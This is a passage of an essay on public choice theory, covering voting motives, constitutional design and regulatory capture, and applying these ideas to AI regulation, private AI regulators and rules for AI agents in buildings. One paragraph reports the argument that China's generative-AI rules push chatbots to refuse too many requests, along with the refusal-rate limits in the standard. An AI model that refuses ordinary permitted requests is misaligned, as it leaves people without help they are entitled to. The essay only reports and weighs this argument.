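The political scientist Steven Kelman thought the symmetry was false. Lee (1988), in *Politics, Ideology, and the Power of Public Choice*, quotes his argument that people think mainly of themselves in personal decisions, but that political decisions encourage them to think about others because the results apply to the whole community. Kelman cited studies in which people voted against their economic interests to support broader ideals. Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, found similar evidence when they compared the effects of personal circumstances and general political outlook across four issues, including unemployment and national health insurance. Self-interest had very little effect on either policy views or votes.

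Later research has not settled how much self-interest shapes political views, and Weeden and Kurzban titled their 2017 paper *Self-Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*. But Lee, an economist who defended public choice, accepted that people often vote for their ideals and argued that the theory can explain it. Suppose someone would gain $10,000 if one party won, and has one chance in ten million of casting the deciding vote. The expected gain from voting for that party is a tenth of a cent. Voting for the other party out of principle therefore costs almost nothing, while buying a greener product costs the full difference in price. People can therefore act on principle more often when they vote than when they shop, even if their motives are the same.

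Lee's argument keeps symmetry but gives up the simpler claim that people vote for their own material benefit. It is also less cheerful about organised groups, because they can affect the details of a law, where acting on principle would cost them money. Lee expected ideals to shape the general direction of environmental laws, for example, and industry to shape their enforcement.

The same arithmetic creates a problem for the theory, because a tenth of a cent is not worth a walk to the polling station, yet many people vote. In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory*, Green and Shapiro (1994) examined the wider family of theories that explain politics by the rational pursuit of individual goals, concentrating on topics where these theories had the best reputation, such as voting cycles and collective action. They complained that researchers rarely tested the theories properly and often revised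 them when they failed. Voter turnout is the standard example. Ginsburg (2002), in *Ways of Criticizing Public Choice*, describes how some theorists attributed turnout to a taste for voting, an explanation that critics rightly called circular. Lee compares voters to fans who cheer at a match, which is plausible, but the theory did not predict it.

Voting cycles are another example. Early models suggested that with many options, majority voting would almost always produce a cycle, in which every option loses to some other. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, compares the search for real cycles to hunting the Loch Ness monster. He and Scott Feld examined elections in which voters ranked the candidates. Every election had a candidate who would have beaten each of the others head to head, and in two thirds of them the majority's preferences among all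 the candidates contained no cycles.

Defenders of the theory have conceded part of the charge. Johnson (1996), who was critical of Green and Shapiro, found "a kernel of truth" in it, and Ginsburg concluded that tests had not borne out the theory's gloomiest implications, though scholars had since refined it. Part of the dispute was over what counts as the theory. Munger (2011), in *Self-Interest and Public Interest*, points out that Green and Shapiro used an article he wrote with Gary Cox as evidence against rational choice. The article showed that political elites put more resources into close races, which raises turnout. Munger also cites David Mayhew's 1974 study of Congress, which found that a legislature designed purely to help its members win re-election would look much like the real one. This close fit is weak evidence for the theory unless rival theories would fit worse. Munger answers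 that critics have not offered a rival theory of how institutions turn individual choices into collective results.

The evidence on officials is also mixed. William Niskanen argued in 1971 that government bureaus try to get the largest budgets they can. The political scientist Leif Lewin found in 1991 that research did not support him. Munger replies that the argument holds even if officials are sincere. In his account, legislators from farming districts tend to oversee the agriculture department, they and its staff both believe its work deserves more money, and committees leave one another's budgets alone. He notes that federal spending per person, in 2010 dollars, rose from $5,500 in 1970 to $12,300 in 2010. But he grants that voters may have wanted this, and his own figures show no growth between 1990 and 2000.

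### What the theory claims about motives

In a passage of his Nobel lecture reprinted by Cafe Hayek (2017), Buchanan assumed only that people place some positive value on their own economic interest, which need not outweigh everything else. *Politics Without Romance* accepts that people act from many motives, that officials may partly pursue what they see as the general interest, and that the strict economic model predicts less well in politics than in markets. Buchanan's assumption still implies that if a tariff becomes more valuable to an industry, its members should lobby harder for it, however much they also care about their country.

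In a 2026 essay on Econlib, Munger restates behavioral symmetry in similar terms. He argues that people have mixed motives in both markets and politics, so differences in their behavior should come from differences in rules and information. For instance, a shopper's choice decides what the shopper gets, while a single vote almost never decides the outcome. In his view, public office does not automatically corrupt people, and markets do not automatically make them selfish. Like Buchanan, he also insists that public choice theory would be empty without the idea of politics as exchange, because it could explain only why government goes wrong.

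This version is easier to defend, but it does not fully answer Kelman, who thought that the setting itself changes which motives people act on. The same person may ask different questions as a juror than as a used-car buyer. Brennan and Buchanan deliberately set this possibility aside. They allowed rules to change what a person gives up by choosing each option, but not what the person wants, and put the burden of proof on anyone who thought otherwise. This is a reasonable way to keep a model simple, but whether people's aims stay the same is an empirical question. The voting studies do not settle it, because they are compatible with both Kelman's explanation and Lee's.

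### Designing rules for bad behaviour

Brennan and Buchanan's most distinctive argument is that a constitution should be designed as though officials were dishonest, even if most are honest. Similarly, someone hiring a builder chooses one with a good reputation but still signs a contract written as though the builder were a cheat, because the contract is meant to protect against dishonesty. Brennan and Buchanan quote the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave".

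The argument also has a mathematical form. Suppose half the monopolists charge $10 above the competitive price, the other half charge no extra, and the harm equals the square of the overcharge. The average overcharge is $5, which would do 25 units of harm. But the average harm is 50, because half the monopolists do 100 and the rest do none. A rule-maker who plans for average behaviour therefore underestimates the damage. Brennan and Buchanan concluded that constitutional design should assume somewhat worse behaviour than the average, though not necessarily the worst imaginable.

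A few selfish people can also change how everyone else behaves. In one of Brennan and Buchanan's games, a mildly generous player cooperates only when at least 90 per cent of the others are likely to do the same. In *How much benevolence is benevolent enough?*, Leeson applies similar reasoning to legislators. Those who care partly about the public may still serve special interests if they doubt that their colleagues will refrain from doing so. In his model, partial goodwill therefore leaves policy no better than pure selfishness would.

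Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge that strict rules have drawbacks. A constitutional ban on budget deficits restrains reckless politicians, but it may also stop sensible ones from responding to a recession. The case for strict rules depends on the assumption that a decline in politicians' behaviour does more harm than an equal improvement does good. This is plausible for the power to confiscate property, but less so in an emergency, when blocking a good decision could do as much harm as allowing a bad one.

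Rules that treat people as selfish might also make them more so. The newsletter essay *Political Cynicism and Public Reason* calls it paradoxical to design democratic institutions around the worst in human nature, because the cynicism may undermine the self-government they are meant to protect. There is some evidence for a related effect. When the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had day-care centres in Haifa fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, perhaps because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for rather than a failure to meet an obligation. The experiment is only indirect evidence about constitutions, because a second legislative chamber or a higher voting threshold does not put a price on an individual's conduct as a fine does.

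Brennan and Buchanan expected the opposite effect. They called public-spirited motives "delicate flowers" that bloom best when social order does not depend on them. A legislator can safely be generous if the rules prevent colleagues from taking advantage. In a 1988 article excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 2151* (2017), they also argued that their cynical model was morally defensible only for improving political rules. This limit would not reassure a citizen who hears every day that all politicians are knaves. Both effects could occur, depending on whether people see a rule as protection against a few cheats or as an insult to everyone.

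However, rules cannot entirely replace public spirit. In *Romance or No Romance?*, Farrant and Paganelli (2016) argue that Buchanan's own model needs citizens with an ethical commitment to defend good rules against rent seekers. Munger also observes that no society could survive if everyone constantly looked for a chance to break their agreements. A rule that requires 61 votes for a road repair will not stop 55 farmers from pushing one through if the clerk who counts the votes is one of them and nobody else is willing to object.

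## Which of these ideas entered debates about AI policy

Writers on AI policy have taken up rent seeking, government failure and constitutional choice, but they often mix these with ideas from outside the Virginia School. The theory of regulatory capture, for example, comes chiefly from the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued in 1971 that established firms may welcome strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep new competitors out.

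The economist Bruce Yandle later explained how such rules win public support. In his account of "bootleggers and Baptists", moral campaigners and profit seekers back the same rule for different reasons. Baptists want a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers want it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The theory is Yandle's own, but he has ties to the Virginia tradition. The libertarian magazine Reason describes him as a public choice specialist with a post at George Mason University's Mercatus Center.

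### Would safety rules shield large AI companies?

Yandle applied his theory to AI in June 2024, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. A year earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked a US Senate committee for an agency to license powerful AI systems. Yandle thought Altman's warnings about danger might be sincere, but that OpenAI also stood to gain from helping to set the standards its rivals must meet. Microsoft and Google called for regulation too, and Yandle feared a "cozy cartel". He also objected to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products alongside officials, because competitors could watch one another's work and would have less reason to attempt anything radical.

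The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It describes the developers' aim as rent seeking, because compliance costs weigh more on small firms. For example, if every developer must pay $5 million a year for safety audits, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on audits, while a start-up with $10 million spends half.

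R Street argues that large developers have a motive to seek such rules because they are under pressure from competitors. Technical leadership has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023. Legislators also depend on the industry's expertise when they write the rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that fear of new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, has repeatedly led to laws that entrench established firms. These points make the danger plausible, but R Street names no AI rule that has actually kept a competitor out.

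### Or do the companies want weaker rules?

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, argue that AI companies mostly use their influence to weaken rules or escape them. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team combined their notes with research on industries such as tobacco and oil. The result was a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

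- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicts of interest, such as officials moving to jobs in the industry
- influence over the market, such as setting standards through industry consortia
- evasion of the law, from ignoring it to retaliating against whistleblowers
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks

The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from articles that the experts had collected, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion. They counted 249 instances in 89 of the articles. Shaping public debate and evading the law were the most frequent categories. The most common argument accompanying the mechanisms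 was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive, and these figures do not measure how much capture there is. The experts chose the first set of articles because they dealt with capture, and lobbying appears in 40 per cent of those but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. The labels also left much room for interpretation. Before discussion, the two labellers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The list has no separate entry for demanding stricter rules, so a company that lobbied for licensing and one that lobbied against it would both count as lobbying. The evidence that companies want weaker rules comes mainly from the arguments recorded, most of which favour less regulation.

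An earlier interview study had similar findings. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, defined capture more narrowly, as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. In 15 interviews, experts described companies steering the agenda, such as by deciding which risks officials discuss. Only three mentioned companies using rules against competitors, and most did not think that US policy was already captured.

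One expert thought developers were not yet seeking barriers to entry because their products had not succeeded commercially. That reason is weaker now, given the fierce market R Street describes. Another thought such barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer described a mechanism close to R Street's, in which large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that only their competitors have to spend more. Wei and colleagues invited nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews reflect the views of informed outsiders.

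Both sides assume that companies use politics to protect their profits and that officials who rely on them for information are easy to influence. They disagree about which rules are profitable, and each could be right about different rules. A leading developer might support a $20 million licence that its rivals cannot afford, but oppose a law that makes it pay for harm its products cause.

Evidence about particular rules could tell the two accounts apart. If R Street is right, large developers should support the detailed text of a strict rule as well as the general idea, small ones should oppose it, and fewer firms should enter the market after it passes. If Birhane and colleagues are right, large developers should focus on seeking exemptions and delays, and drafts should become weaker after these developers meet officials. Wei and colleagues' findings fit the second account better. Many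 companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and interviewees described attempts to narrow the European Union's AI Act by raising the computing-power threshold at which a model counts as advanced. But this evidence dates from before the rules took effect, so it cannot show how they affected competition.

Neither pattern would prove capture in Wei and colleagues' sense. A rule that burdens small firms may still prevent enough harm to be worth having, and a weaker draft may have lost only unnecessary paperwork requirements.

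### Comparing AI rules with real alternatives

Some writers cite government failure when weighing AI rules against the alternatives. In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel warned that licensing AI products would hold back small firms and open-source software and so lead to "government failures". He proposed that policymakers first demonstrate a problem, then define the outcome they want, list the possible solutions and rank them. The list would include doing nothing, as the baseline for measuring costs and benefits. Broughel took these steps from existing US guidance on regulation, and complained that regulators often analyse only the option they have already chosen.

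Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, starts from the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 criticised the habit of comparing real arrangements with an ideal and calling the real ones inefficient. Buchanan made much the same complaint, but Zhang takes it from Demsetz. Zhang argues that an AI system's mistakes justify human oversight only if people would do better, and that companies' failings justify licences or audits only if government can handle the problem better than the companies can.

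Zhang also criticises China's rules for generative AI, arguing that they demand zero risk and so push chatbots to refuse too many requests. However, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) reports that the technical standard for these rules requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The standard is therefore less absolute than Zhang suggests and limits excessive refusal as well as harmful answers, although it does not show whether the balance is right.

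An ideal market needs the same scrutiny as an ideal regulator. Zhang asks for the strengths and weaknesses of both the proposal and the status quo, but he also describes an ideal market when he writes that companies under enough market pressure will keep making their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". A company has good reason to fix a fault that its customers notice, but less reason to prevent harm to people who never buy its product. In *The Dual Imperative*, Carvão (2024) draws attention to what society loses when AI goes unregulated, and proposes combining regulation with innovation. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* adds that if regulation is left to industry, private companies choose values for everyone else.

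*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, an opinion piece from the International Center for Law & Economics that names the Virginia school, goes further than Broughel or Zhang. It argues that neither federal nor state government can regulate AI effectively, because officials lack the necessary knowledge and politics would turn limited oversight into expansive control. The argument about knowledge comes from the Austrian economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, and the Committee for Justice says the author, Depp, draws on them. The argument about politics resembles the Virginia school's arguments about incentives. Neither is enough to reject every possible rule, since even an ill-informed regulator may do better than none in a particular case. The center was more moderate in its comments to the White House science office, asking for regulation only where it corrects a demonstrated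 market failure and its benefits exceed its costs.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, propose a plan meant to answer both complaints. They accept that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules and that companies have no democratic authority to settle questions of value. Under their plan, government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators that can achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but may choose which.

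The main example is the risk that someone uses an advanced model to make a biological weapon. A government panel of experts would license firms whose tests give high confidence that a model does not make this easier, and every developer of advanced models would have to hire a licensed firm. The testing firms would compete on price and efficiency, but not on how much safety they deliver, because a firm that missed the government's target could lose its licence.

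The plan has its own risk of capture, because a private regulator is paid by the companies it checks. Suppose a regulator earns $20 million a year, including $2 million from a developer that will leave if its model fails the check. Passing an unsafe model is more profitable unless the chance of losing the licence, and all its income, is above 10 per cent. If the developer provides $16 million of that income, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. The risk is therefore greatest where a few large companies dominate.

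Hadfield and Clark recognise this problem. They say that competition among regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, and they cite two warnings from other industries. Credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight, failed before the 2008 financial crisis, and US aviation officials supervised Boeing too weakly before the crashes of its 737 MAX. R Street, which also favours competing private regulators but without the public licence, cites credit-rating agencies as an encouraging example. On the risk of capture, Hadfield and Clark argue that government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but they concede that their plan cannot create the political will to do so. Their own positions deserve scrutiny too, because in the 2023 version they listed affiliations with OpenAI and Anthropic,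 two companies that such a system would regulate.

### Constitutions for AI agents

The most direct borrowing from *The Calculus of Consent* comes from engineering. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) considers buildings where AI agents act for tenants, owners and operators whose interests conflict. Agents that are safe individually may do harm together. For instance, if every flat's agent turns on the heating in the same cheap hour, they may overload the building's electricity supply.

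Ghoroghi applies Buchanan and Tullock's distinction between choosing rules and making choices within them to AI agents that manage a building. Ordinary rules would cover matters such as energy tariffs and permitted room temperatures. Higher rules would bind every agent, whoever built it, and govern how the ordinary rules may change. They would also be harder to amend. A "digital twin", a continuously updated computer model of the building, would check the agents' decisions and block any command that broke the rules. Ghoroghi leaves open how hard each rule should be to amend, which is similar to the book's question of how many people must agree. The paper sets out a research agenda with twelve open questions and does not test a working system. Ghoroghi acknowledges that the digital twin may be wrong.

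Other work on AI uses the word "constitution" without drawing on this theory. Anthropic uses it for the principles on which it trains its Claude models. In the method it introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. As Ghoroghi points out, this shapes the character of a single model, whereas his rules would limit what many different agents can do, whatever their character. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a constitution is a prioritised list of rules that a computer search selects for producing stable groups of agents. *AgentCity* (2026) draws on Hobbes, Rousseau and Rawls instead, and compares giving all agents the same rules to Rawls's veil of ignorance. But a rule can apply equally to everyone even if its author knew whom it would favour, which is the knowledge Rawls's veil is meant to exclude.

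Ghoroghi's analogy has a similar weakness. He describes constitutional choice as choosing rules in ignorance of the future, and his examples include energy prices over 25 years and the changing climate. Buchanan and Tullock instead needed people to be uncertain about which side of later decisions they would be on. A landlord and a tenant may be equally unsure about the price of gas in 2050, but both know who owns the building and who pays the rent.

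The book's argument also rests on the consent of the people who will bear the costs. Ghoroghi's agents act for such people, whose consent could in principle support the rules, but his definition of a constitution does not require it. An agent's compliance does not replace that consent. For example, the agents of a landlord and a tenant could both obey a rule that keeps the heating at 16 degrees, even if the tenant, who has to live in the cold, never agreed to it.
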